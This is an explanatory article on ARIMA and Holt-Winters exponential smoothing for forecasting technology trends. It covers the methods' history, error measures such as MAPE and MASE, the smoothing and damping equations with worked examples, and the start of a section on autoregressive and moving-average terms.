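# ARIMA and Holt-Winters Exponential Smoothing in Technology Forecasting

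## Forecasting a technology from its own past values

ARIMA models and Holt-Winters exponential smoothing are statistical methods that forecast a quantity from its own past values. Both extend a time series (measurements of one quantity in time order, usually at equal intervals) some number of periods ahead, called the horizon. Exponential smoothing forecasts from averages in which older observations get geometrically smaller weights. The Holt-Winters version keeps running estimates of the level (the current underlying value), the trend (the change in level per period) and the seasonality (a pattern that repeats over a fixed cycle, such as a year). ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, relates each value or change in a series to earlier values or changes and to earlier forecast errors.

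ARIMA and Holt-Winters forecast a series using only its own past values. *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* (Winters, 1960) lists what exponential smoothing ignores when the series is a product's sales, including the state of the market and the economy, competing products, price changes and advertising. It leaves these out because a firm that needs a new forecast every month for tens of thousands of products cannot build a model of customer behaviour for each one. Technology forecasters who use these methods leave out factors such as research spending, physical limits and government policy, and assume that these will keep affecting the series as they did in the past.

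A technology's past values sometimes look like a good basis for forecasting it. In 2013 dollars, solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, while the inflation-adjusted price of coal was about the same in 2013 as in 1890. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) use these histories to ask, as a sceptic might, why solar should not start getting more expensive and coal much cheaper. They answer that each technology's costs have their own explanation, but long-run trends have been consistent enough to forecast without knowing it.

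Technology forecasters also use growth curves, experience curves and expert judgement. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends and found time-series methods and growth curves both still popular. A growth curve is a fixed function of time, often S-shaped, and the forecaster has to pick the shape before fitting it. An experience curve (Wright's law) relates unit cost to cumulative production, so a cost forecast for 2035 also needs a production forecast for that year. Expert judgement, which the Delphi method collects by sending questionnaires to a panel, can take account of news that is not yet in the data. But experts can also err in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

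Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to Robert G. Brown, a US Navy analyst who in 1944 devised a way to track submarines so that destroyers could aim depth charges. In the early 1950s Brown adapted the idea to forecast demand for spare parts, and the Navy adopted it across its inventory systems because it needed less stored data than a moving average. Charles C. Holt independently developed methods for trends and seasons in a 1957 memorandum that stayed unpublished until 2004. Winters tested them on sales data in 1960, and the Holt-Winters method is named after both men. The theory behind ARIMA is older. Yule introduced autoregressive models in 1926 and Wold combined them with Slutsky's moving-average models in 1938, but Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, date their practical use to the mid-1960s, when computers became cheap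 enough to fit them. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, who had first worked together on keeping the yield of a chemical process steady, turned the theory into a step-by-step procedure in a 1970 book, *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*. Ljung (2019), in *George Box's Contributions to Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, reports that Box later recalled that what reaction there was "tended to be negative".

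### The series

Unit costs are the best-studied technology series, and they are short. Farmer and Lafond assembled 66 of them, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's database. The longest, for milk in the United States, covers 79 years, and the shortest, for the sweetener sorbitol, covers 8. Many have only 15 or 20 yearly points. Noise differs a lot between technologies and grows with the speed of improvement. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives yearly changes a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points around the average rate for a technology whose cost falls 5% a year, and about 10 points for one whose cost falls 10% a year. Some of the noise comes from measurement, because the products themselves change. A television today, for example, is much better than one from 1960, so the two prices are not for the same product.

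Performance series (transistors per chip, hard-disk capacity) have similar lengths, and they often move in jumps because a record stands until someone beats it. Patent and publication counts are usually annual and can go back many decades. Patent offices typically publish applications about 18 months after filing, so a recent dip in patent counts may only reflect this delay.

Sales series are denser and more seasonal. Winters used seven years of monthly sales of a cooking utensil, five years of two-monthly sales of one can size of paint in one colour, and seven years of monthly counts of cellars dug for prefabricated houses. Network traffic series are even denser because operators can log traffic every few minutes, which yields thousands of points within weeks, and they show daily and weekly cycles on top of any growth. AI test results are much sparser. New points appear at irregular dates,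 when developers release models, a given test may stay informative for only a few years, and a percentage score cannot exceed 100. A forecaster has to turn these results into a regular series before using either method, for instance by taking the best score to date at the end of each quarter.

These differences limit which models a forecaster can fit. A Holt-Winters model of monthly data needs twelve initial seasonal factors, and Winters used the first three years of the utensil series to estimate them and the other starting values. Yearly cost data need no seasonal factors, but 15 points are enough to estimate little more than an average rate of change and a measure of scatter.

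### Shocks, differences and logarithms

Suppose inventors in a small field file 10, 12, 13, 16 and 18 patents in five successive years. Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous value, which gives 2, 1, 3 and 2. (For seasonal data, one can instead subtract the value from the same season a year earlier.) The aim is to bring the series closer to being stationary, which means that its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. The patent counts are clearly not stationary, since they average 11 in the first two years and 17 in the last two. The differences stay around 2 and could be stationary, though four values are too few to tell.

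Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. At a lag of one period a common estimate is

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-\bar{y})(y_{t-1}-\bar{y})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the series. The sequences 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 contain the same numbers and so have the same mean and variance. But $r_1$ is 0.5 for the sequence that stays put and then switches, and about −0.83 for the one that alternates. Order is information, and ARIMA models exploit it. Some autocorrelation is an artefact, however. Farmer and Lafond point out that averaging a cost over each year can create substantial autocorrelation in the yearly changes even when the underlying process has none.

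The simplest model that produces a trend is the random walk with drift. The next value is the last value plus a constant $\mu$ (the drift) plus a shock $\varepsilon_t$, the part of the new observation that the model could not have predicted:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

The natural estimate of the drift is the average past change, which for the patent counts is (18 − 10)/4 = 2. The forecast $h$ periods ahead is the last value plus $h$ times the drift, so 20, 22 and 24 for the next three years. Say the sixth year brings 21 patents. The shock is then +1, and it stays: the forecast for the seventh year starts from 21 and not from the 20 that the model had projected. A straight line fitted by regression behaves differently. As Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, explains, such a line passes through the centre of the data and barely moves when one new point arrives. (Whether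 technology trends wander like the random walk or keep returning to a fixed line is a large question in its own right.)

Uncertainty grows with the horizon because shocks accumulate. If the shocks are independent, the variance of their sum after $h$ periods is $h$ times the variance of one shock. The prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, therefore widens with the square root of $h$, so it is twice as wide four years ahead as one year ahead. This calculation leaves out the error in estimating the drift.

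Costs usually fall by something closer to a constant percentage each year than a constant dollar amount, and logarithms turn a constant percentage decline into a straight line. For example, a cost that starts at 100 and drops 10% a year falls to 90, 81 and then 72.9. The yearly drops shrink from 10 to 9 to 8.1, but the natural logarithms (4.605, 4.500, 4.394 and 4.289) fall by about 0.105 every time. A random walk with drift on the logarithms therefore models steady percentage change with shocks that are also percentages.

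As Nau stresses, the drift estimate depends only on the first and last values, so it can change with the starting year the forecaster chooses. The solar module price fell by a factor of about 2,330 from 1956 to 2013, or nearly 13% a year, but the average decline since 1980 was about 10% a year. Starting from $0.82 per watt, the faster rate gives a 2030 price of about 8 cents and the slower rate about 14 cents.

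### How forecasters judge a forecast

A forecasting method has to at least beat the naive forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one. The naive forecast takes almost no effort to compute and is often hard to improve on over short horizons. In a history of forecasting from a single series, Kyriazi and Thomakos treat such simple methods as the baselines against which anyone proposing a more complex method must test it.

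The test has to use data that the model was not fitted to. The statistician Rob Hyndman says in SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) that "a model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well"; a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit any history perfectly. The forecaster therefore sets aside the end of the series as a hold-out sample, fits the model to the rest, and compares its forecasts with the held-out values.

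A single hold-out tests a method from only one starting date, which may have been a lucky one. Hindcasts repeat the test from successive past dates, each time using only the data available then. Winters did this in 1960. After the first 36 months of the utensil series, the procedure was to forecast a month, update with the actual figure, and forecast again. Winters also tried different smoothing weights on those later months, so the test was less strict than one on data not used for tuning. Farmer and Lafond hindcast the 53 technologies with statistically significant improvement, using six years of data at a time to forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts, but they overlap heavily and so provide much less evidence than 6,391 independent trials would. Few of the series are long enough to test the longest horizons.

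Four measures of error appear throughout the literature. Here $y_t$ is the actual value, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast, $n$ is the number of forecasts and $T$ is the number of observations used in fitting.

The mean absolute error is in the units of the series:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \lvert y_t-\hat{y}_t\rvert$$

The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the actual value:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \left\lvert\frac{y_t-\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right\rvert$$

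The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the average of actual and forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{n}\sum \frac{\lvert y_t-\hat{y}_t\rvert}{y_t+\hat{y}_t}$$

The mean absolute scaled error divides the MAE by the average error that one-step naive forecasts would have made within the fitting data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lvert y_t-y_{t-1}\rvert}$$

Suppose the patent counts for years six to eight are 21, 22 and 26. The random walk with drift gave forecasts of 20, 22 and 24, and the naive forecast was 18 for all three years.

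| Measure | Random walk with drift | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.0 patents | 5.0 patents |
| MAPE | 4.2% | 21.1% |
| sMAPE | 4.3% | 23.9% |
| MASE | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The naive forecast has a MASE of 2.5 rather than 1 because MASE divides by the naive forecast's errors one year ahead, while the test includes forecasts up to three years ahead. At long horizons, a method with a MASE above 1 can therefore still be more accurate than the naive forecast, so its score has to be compared with the naive forecast's score.

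MAPE is the most familiar of the four measures and the easiest to misread. An error of 3 patents is 3% when the actual count is 100 and 300% when it is 1. If a forecaster is off by 3% in nine years and by 300% in the tenth, the MAPE is 32.7%, which is far from the error in any single year. If an actual count is zero, MAPE is undefined. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, note that a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage, so choosing methods by MAPE favours those that forecast low. These problems matter for young technologies, whose patent counts, sales and test scores all start near zero. They matter much less for costs, where the typical error shrinks along with the cost and a percentage is the natural unit.

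sMAPE does not really cure the problem. When the actual value is close to zero the forecast is usually close to zero too, as the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* points out, and the division is as unstable as before. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE after trying the usual measures on three ordinary series, among them monthly sales of a lubricant that had months with no sales. MASE was the only one of the measures they compared that worked on all three. It fails only when the fitting data never change, since the denominator is then zero. Farmer and Lafond scale their errors in a similar spirit: they take the error in the logarithm of cost and divide it by the standard deviation of that technology's yearly changes, which lets them put milk and transistors in the same test.

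## How Holt-Winters exponential smoothing works

The naive forecast uses only the latest observation, which may have been unusually high or low. An average of the whole series has the opposite fault, because a value from twenty years ago counts as much as last year's. Simple exponential smoothing is a compromise. It keeps one running number, the level $\ell_t$, and moves it part of the way towards each new observation $y_t$:

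$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$$

The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The forecast for every future period is the current level, so $\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \ell_t$, where the subscript means "for period $t+h$, using data up to period $t$".

Suppose the level is 50, $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the next observation is 60. The new level is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53. This update is equivalent to $\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha e_t$, where $e_t$ is the error of the one-step forecast. Here the forecast was 10 too low, so the level rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3.

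Replacing $\ell_{t-1}$ by its own formula, then $\ell_{t-2}$ by its formula and so on, shows how much each past value counts:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + \alpha(1-\alpha)y_{t-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2y_{t-2} + \dots + (1-\alpha)^t\ell_0$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.3, the weights are 0.3, 0.21, 0.147, 0.103 and so on, each 70% of the one before. The five latest observations carry 83% of the total weight, compared with 41% when $\alpha$ is 0.1. The last term is the remaining contribution of the starting level $\ell_0$, which the forecaster has to supply.

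The textbook chapter *7.1 Simple exponential smoothing* recommends the method for data with no clear trend or seasonal pattern. On a trending series, its forecasts lag behind the actual values. If a series rises by 5 every period, the level rises as fast only when $\alpha$ times the forecast error equals 5. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the one-step forecasts settle at nearly 17 below the actual values.

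### Holt's level and trend

Holt's method removes the lag by adding a running estimate of the trend, $b_t$:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)b_{t-1}$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \ell_t + h\,b_t$$

The new level is a weighted average of the observation and its forecast. The new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in level and the old trend.

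Suppose the level is 100, the trend is 5, $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.3. The forecast for the next period is 105, and the observed value is 109.

- The new level is 0.5 × 109 + 0.5 × 105 = 107.
- The level has risen by 7, so the new trend is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.6.
- The forecast two periods ahead is 107 + 2 × 5.6 = 118.2.

The error of 4 raised the level by $\alpha$ × 4 = 2 above the forecast and the trend by $\alpha\beta$ × 4 = 0.6. Some textbooks and programs use $\beta$ for the product $\alpha\beta$, which is 0.15 here, so anyone comparing published trend parameters has to check which definition each source uses.

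The weights on past data no longer decline geometrically. For these parameters, the one-step forecast gives the latest observation a weight of 0.65 and the three before it 0.38, 0.18 and 0.06. The next few observations get small negative weights because of the trend: a high value several periods ago means that the series has grown less since then.

Holt's forecasts lie on a straight line, which fits poorly when a cost falls by a constant percentage and eventually goes below zero. If a product costs $20 and its cost is falling by $3 a year, the forecast reaches zero before the end of the seventh year. Smoothing the logarithm of the cost avoids both problems.

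### Winters' seasonal terms

Winters' version adds a seasonal factor for each period of the cycle, four for quarterly data and twelve for monthly data. Let $m$ be the number of periods in the cycle and $s_t$ the seasonal factor. In the additive version, the factor is an amount to add to the level:

$$\ell_t = \alpha(y_t-s_{t-m}) + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)b_{t-1}$$

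$$s_t = \gamma(y_t-\ell_t) + (1-\gamma)s_{t-m}$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \ell_t + h\,b_t + s_{t+h-m}$$

In the multiplicative version, the factor is a proportion of the level. The trend equation stays the same and the other three become:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\frac{y_t}{s_{t-m}} + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})$$

$$s_t = \gamma\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\gamma)s_{t-m}$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = (\ell_t + h\,b_t)\,s_{t+h-m}$$

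These forecast equations hold for horizons up to one full seasonal cycle, after which the forecaster reuses the same seasonal factors. Goodwin (2010), in *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing*, gives an example of the multiplicative forecast. In January the level of sales is 500 units, the trend is 5 units a month, and March has a seasonal factor of 1.2, meaning that March sales usually run 20% above the level. The forecast for March, two months ahead, is (500 + 2 × 5) × 1.2 = 612 units.

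Here is a longer example with invented data, the quarterly sales of a laboratory instrument that sells badly in summer:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 121 | 96 | 143 | 115 |
| Year 2 | 140 | 165 | 128 | 187 | 155 |

The averages rise by 40 over four quarters, so the starting trend is 10 per quarter. The second average, 155, is the level at the middle of year 2, one and a half quarters before Q4. The level in Q4 is therefore 155 + 15 = 170, and counting back gives 160, 150 and 140 for the earlier quarters of that year. Dividing each quarter's sales by its level gives seasonal factors of 1.0, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1. Year 1 gives the same factors because the example has no noise in its first two years. With real data, the two years would give different factors, which would then be averaged.

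Year 3 does have noise. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0.3 and $\gamma$ = 0.4, the multiplicative equations give:

| Year 3 | Forecast | Actual | New level | New trend | New seasonal factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 180.0 | 190 | 185.0 | 11.5 | 1.011 |
| Q2 | 216.2 | 209 | 193.3 | 10.5 | 1.093 |
| Q3 | 163.0 | 176 | 211.9 | 13.0 | 0.812 |
| Q4 | 247.3 | 242 | 222.4 | 12.2 | 1.095 |

In Q3, for instance, sales of 176 are low for the year but high for a summer quarter. Dividing sales by the old summer factor of 0.8 gives 220. The expected level was 203.8, and the new level is halfway between the two. Sales are 83% of that new level, so the summer factor rises from 0.8 to 0.812. At the end of the year, the forecasts for the four quarters of year 4 are 237, 270, 210 and 297.

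The multiplicative version usually suits a growing series, as the same data show. The summer dip was 20% of the level in both years, but it grew from 24 units in year 1, when the level was 120, to 32 units in year 2, when the level was 160. An additive model would average the two dips and subtract 28 units the next summer, but a 20% dip from that summer's level of 200 would be 40 units. The textbook chapter *7.3 Holt-Winters' seasonal method* recommends the additive version when the seasonal swings stay roughly constant. The additive version also suits data that have already been converted to logarithms because, as Nau explains, logarithms turn a multiplicative pattern into an additive one.

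Plotting the data is the quickest way to choose between additive and multiplicative seasonality, because growth in a series does not settle the choice by itself. In *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure*, Chatfield (1978) plotted seven monthly economic series, including two growing ones from Canada. The seasonal swings in manufacturing output got larger as output rose, while those in hourly earnings got smaller as earnings rose.

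The four seasonal factors in the example initially add up to 4, but after year 3 they add up to about 4.01 because the equations update only one factor each quarter. Over many years, this drift can mix up the level with the seasonal factors. For the additive version, Gardner reports that the errors in the level and the seasonal factors cancel, so the forecasts are unaffected. The factors still need rescaling before anyone interprets them, for example to say how bad summers are.

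### Damping the trend

Holt's method projects the latest trend forever at full strength. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, argued that this is reasonable only at short horizons, because straight-line forecasts had tended to overshoot at long ones. They added a damping parameter $\phi$ that shrinks the trend a little more in each further period:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+\phi b_{t-1})$$

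$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\phi b_{t-1}$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \ell_t + (\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_t$$

With $\phi$ between 0 and 1, the forecasts level off towards $\ell_t + b_t\,\phi/(1-\phi)$. Starting again from a level of 107 and a trend of 5.6, a $\phi$ of 0.8 gives increments of 4.5, 3.6, 2.9 and so on. The two-step forecast is 115.1 instead of 118.2, and the forecasts never go above 129.4. The limit is very sensitive to $\phi$, rising to 157.4 when $\phi$ is 0.9 and 381.4 when $\phi$ is 0.98. With a $\phi$ of 0.98, the forecasts follow an almost straight line over a decade or so.

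Setting $\phi$ to 1 gives Holt's method, and setting it to 0 gives simple smoothing. Values above 1 make the trend grow exponentially, which Gardner and McKenzie thought was probably dangerous in an automatic system. A forecaster can estimate $\phi$ from the data along with the other parameters, which damps erratic trends but not persistent ones. In a sample of 111 series, Gardner and McKenzie found that the fitted model damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly trends but only about 20% of the yearly ones, most of which were strong. Yearly technology data with decades of steady improvement resemble those yearly series, so the estimated $\phi$ will often be near 1, and damping will do little to reduce forecast error if progress later slows.

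The seasonal versions can also use a damped trend, with $\phi b_{t-1}$ in place of $b_{t-1}$ in the updates and the damped sum in place of $h\,b_t$ in the forecast.

### Choosing starting values and parameters

Every version needs starting values. For a series without seasons, a common choice is to fit a straight line to the data and use its intercept as the starting level and its slope as the starting trend. For a seasonal series, Chatfield estimated the starting trend and seasonal factors from the first two years, much as in the invented example.

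Studies disagree about how much the choice of starting values matters. The original test of Holt's method on 1,001 series obtained them by running the smoothing backwards from the end of each series, which often produced negative first forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie used a regression line instead, and the average percentage error 18 periods ahead fell from 48.3% to 24.8%. But according to Gardner, when Makridakis and Hibon re-examined the same series in 1991, they found little difference in average accuracy between several ways of starting, including one that set all the starting values to zero. There is still an arithmetical reason to take care with a short yearly series. In simple smoothing, the starting level still has 21% of the weight after 15 observations when $\alpha$ is 0.1, but practically none when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

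To choose the smoothing parameters, a program searches for the values that minimize the sum of squared errors from one-step forecasts over the historical data. Gardner recommends starting the search from several different points because the sum can have more than one local minimum.

Older guides gave typical values instead, such as 0.1 to 0.3 for the level parameter. On Chatfield's seven series, the best level parameter ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and the trend parameter from 0.03 to 0.20. The seasonal parameter ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 on the six series that had one. Chatfield concluded that forecasters should estimate the parameters rather than guess them. Exact values matter less, since changing the level or seasonal parameter by 0.1 or 0.2 made little difference. Minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones also made little difference.

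Values near the ends of the range have simple meanings:

| Parameter | Near 0 | Near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (level) | New data barely move the level from its starting path | The level is the latest observation, after seasonal adjustment |
| $\beta$ (trend) | The trend keeps its starting value | The trend is the latest change in level |
| $\gamma$ (season) | The seasonal factors keep their starting values | Each factor comes from its latest occurrence alone |
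| $\phi$ (damping) | The forecasts are flat | The forecasts follow a straight line |

Holt's method becomes a random walk with drift when $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0, with the drift fixed at the starting trend, and a fixed straight line when $\alpha$ = $\beta$ = 0. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2011) report that fitting the damped-trend method to real data usually ends at one of these special cases, and they offer this flexibility as one explanation of its success. In a yearly data example from the textbook chapter *7.2 Trend methods*, the fitted model was nearly a random walk with drift, because the level followed the observations closely and the trend parameter was so small that the estimated trend stayed at 2.102 per year throughout.

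Parameter values near 0 or 1 are suspect in a seasonal model, even though they fall within the usual range. Gardner describes monthly models in which such values give some old observations more weight than recent ones.

A seasonal model also needs enough complete cycles. Monthly Holt-Winters has sixteen numbers to estimate: three smoothing parameters, a level, a trend and eleven seasonal factors (the twelfth follows from the other eleven). The arithmetical minimum is therefore seventeen months of data. Some software accepts less. SAS's *Data Requirements* puts the minimum for one procedure at about one seasonal cycle, but warns that the results may be poor without much more data. *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (Hyndman and Kostenko, 2007) explains that meeting the minimum does not ensure a good estimate of the seasons. Noisier series need more data, and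 there is no simple rule for how much. Two cycles are enough to compute starting values, as in the example above, but they give only two observations of each season, so a forecaster can't tell from the data whether one of them was a fluke.

### The statistical model behind the method

For decades, exponential smoothing was a set of update rules with no agreed statistical model behind it. The rules give a single number for each future period, without estimating the likely error. In 1997, Ord, Koehler and Snyder supplied a model that covered both the additive and the multiplicative versions. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (2002), by Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, extended this to a family of methods that forecasters call ETS, for error, trend and seasonal.

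A state-space model consists of an equation for the observation and equations for how the unobserved components (here the level, trend and seasonal factors) change. For Holt's method with additive errors, OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* gives a model that amounts to the following, where $\hat{y}_{t|t-1}$ is the one-step forecast (the old level plus the old trend) and $\beta$ is as defined above:

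$$y_t = \hat{y}_{t|t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

$$\ell_t = \hat{y}_{t|t-1}+\alpha\varepsilon_t$$

$$b_t - b_{t-1} = \alpha\beta\varepsilon_t$$

The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. These are Holt's own updates with the forecast error treated as a random shock. Part of each shock stays in the level and a smaller part stays in the trend. (The versions with additive errors also correspond to particular ARIMA models.)

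The model makes it possible to work out prediction intervals. A shock raises the level by $\alpha$ times its size and the trend by $\alpha\beta$ times its size, so its effect $j$ periods later is $\alpha+\alpha\beta j$ times the shock. Adding up the variances gives the variance of the forecast error $h$ periods ahead:

$$\sigma^2\left[1+\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}(\alpha+\alpha\beta j)^2\right]$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 4 in the earlier worked example. Two periods ahead, the standard deviation is 4 × √(1 + 0.65²), or about 4.8, so the 95% interval around 118.2 runs from about 109 to 128. Ten periods ahead, the standard deviation is 4.05 times $\sigma$. The square-root rule for a random walk would give 3.16 times $\sigma$, which is too low because it leaves out changes in the trend. For simple smoothing with $\alpha$ at 0.3, the correct multiple is only 1.35. Gardner warns that forecasters have often applied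 the square-root rule to smoothing methods for which it is wrong.

Each method has a version with additive errors and a version with multiplicative errors, in which the error is a percentage of the forecast. With the same parameters, both versions give the same point forecasts, but the multiplicative version's prediction intervals get wider as the series gets larger. The multiplicative version therefore suits a growing product whose sales vary by roughly the same percentage each month.

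Intervals from these formulas still tend to be too narrow because the formulas treat the model, the smoothing parameters and the starting values as known. As Goodwin points out, the forecaster is unsure of all three. A Bayesian version by Bermúdez and colleagues allows for uncertainty in the parameters and starting values, but the calculation is considerably more complicated. In a test on a large collection of series, its 90% intervals contained 91% of the monthly observations and 88% of the quarterly ones.

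Another way to estimate the parameters is to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model. The program can search for the smoothing parameters and starting values together. The textbook chapter *7.6 Estimation and model selection* notes that this gives the same answer as minimising squared errors when the errors are additive, but a different answer when they are multiplicative. Gardner counts 13 starting values and 4 parameters in a monthly model with a damped trend, so the search can be large.

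The likelihood also gives a way to choose between variants. OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* lists nine, since the trend can be absent, straight or damped and the season can be absent, additive or multiplicative. It leaves out multiplicative trends because they tend to forecast poorly. Two kinds of error make eighteen models. A variant with more parameters will nearly always fit the past better, so the forecaster compares scores that penalise parameters, such as the corrected Akaike information criterion, and picks the lowest:

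$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, $n$ the number of observations and $k$ the number of estimated quantities, including starting values and the error variance. For a 15-year series, the penalty is 8.2 for simple smoothing ($k$ = 3) and 16.7 for Holt's method ($k$ = 5). With additive errors, Holt's method has to cut the sum of squared errors by about 43% to get the lower AICc. It does this easily when a cost falls steadily. It may not when the series is noisy and the trend weak, and AICc then selects simple smoothing, which gives flat forecasts even if the technology is improving. AICc can't be used to choose between ETS and ARIMA models because, as OTexts' *8.10 ARIMA vs ETS* explains, ARIMA software computes the likelihood differently.

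Such criteria have not clearly improved on using the same method for every series. In a review of research up to the mid-2000s, Gardner judged that applying a damped trend to every series was still hard to beat.

### What the method needs from the data

Exponential smoothing does not require a stationary series. A forecaster can apply Holt's method to rising or falling data without differencing, because its level and trend equations account for the movement.

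Holt-Winters requires the components to change slowly compared with how quickly the equations update their estimates. Suppose a series without noise has been rising by 5 a year, and a structural break (a lasting change in the process that produces it) raises this to 10. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.3, Holt's method makes one-step errors of 5.0, 6.8, 6.6 and 5.6 over the next four years, after which its trend estimate is 8.6, a fairly quick response by the standards of fitted models. With $\beta$ = 0.03, the trend estimate after four years is only about 5.4. Larger parameters speed up the response but also make the forecasts react more to noise.

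A single outlier causes similar trouble because the equations treat it as information about the level and trend. Goodwin describes a remedy by Gelper and colleagues, which limits how far an observation can be from its forecast. For example, if the forecast is 400, the limit is 60 and sales are 700, the method records 460. In technology data, a genuine breakthrough also looks like an outlier at first, so the method may wrongly reduce it.

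The seasonal pattern also has to be stable. In Chatfield's series of monthly television licences, a small seasonal pattern vanished after four or five years. A seasonal model fitted to the whole series kept estimating seasonal factors from noise after that. When Chatfield removed the seasonal component from the model, the best level parameter rose from 0.3 to 0.8 and the mean squared forecast error fell by more than half. Setting $\gamma$ to zero would not have had the same effect, because the starting seasonal factors would have stayed in the forecasts.

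Standard Holt-Winters handles only one seasonal cycle. Half-hourly electricity demand has daily and weekly cycles, as does network traffic. James Taylor extended the method for electricity demand by adding a seasonal equation for each extra cycle.

The equations require one observation in every period. For missing or irregularly spaced data, Gardner describes a method by Wright that gives a missing value zero weight and adjusts the weights on later observations for the length of the gap. A patent series that begins with several years of zero patents needs the additive versions, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and multiplicative errors require strictly positive data.

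Most cost, patent and performance series have one value per year, which sums or averages over the seasons, so there is no seasonal pattern to estimate. Holt-Winters then reduces to Holt's method, with or without damping. As with the television licences, setting a cycle length anyway, say four years, adds seasonal factors that can only fit noise unless the technology really does move in four-year cycles.

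## How ARIMA models work and how the Box-Jenkins procedure fits them

An ARIMA(p,d,q) model differences the series d times, then predicts each value of the differenced series from the p values and q shocks before it. It does not use the level, trend and seasonal factors of Holt-Winters.

### Autoregressive and moving-average terms

An autoregressive model, AR(p), is a regression of a series on its own last p values:

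$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose the yearly growth of a patent count, in percent, follows an AR(1) model with $c$ = 2 and $\phi_1$ = 0.6. The long-run average growth is $c/(1-\phi_1)$ = 5%. After a year of 15% growth, the forecasts for the next three years are 11%, 8.6% and 7.2%. The gap between the forecast and the average shrinks by 40% each year.

An AR(1) series is stationary only if $\phi_1$ lies between −1 and 1. The effect of a shock after $j$ periods is $\phi_1^{\,j}$ times its original size, which fades inside that range. If $\phi_1$ is 1, the shock never fades and the series is a random walk, and if $\phi_1$ is above 1, the effect grows without limit. With more lags, the effect of every shock must still die out, which requires every root of $1-\phi_1z-\dots-\phi_pz^p=0$ to be larger than 1 in absolute value.

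A moving-average model, MA(q), uses past shocks instead of past values:

$$y_t = c + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q}$$

The moving-average (MA) part of an ARIMA model uses past shocks rather than averaging past observations as exponential smoothing does. In an MA(1) model, a shock affects its own period and the next one, then disappears. For example, if some orders slip from December to January, December's sales are unexpectedly low and January's are high, so $\theta_1$, the coefficient on the previous period's shock, is negative. Some textbooks and programs subtract the $\theta$ terms instead of adding them, so their coefficients have the opposite sign.

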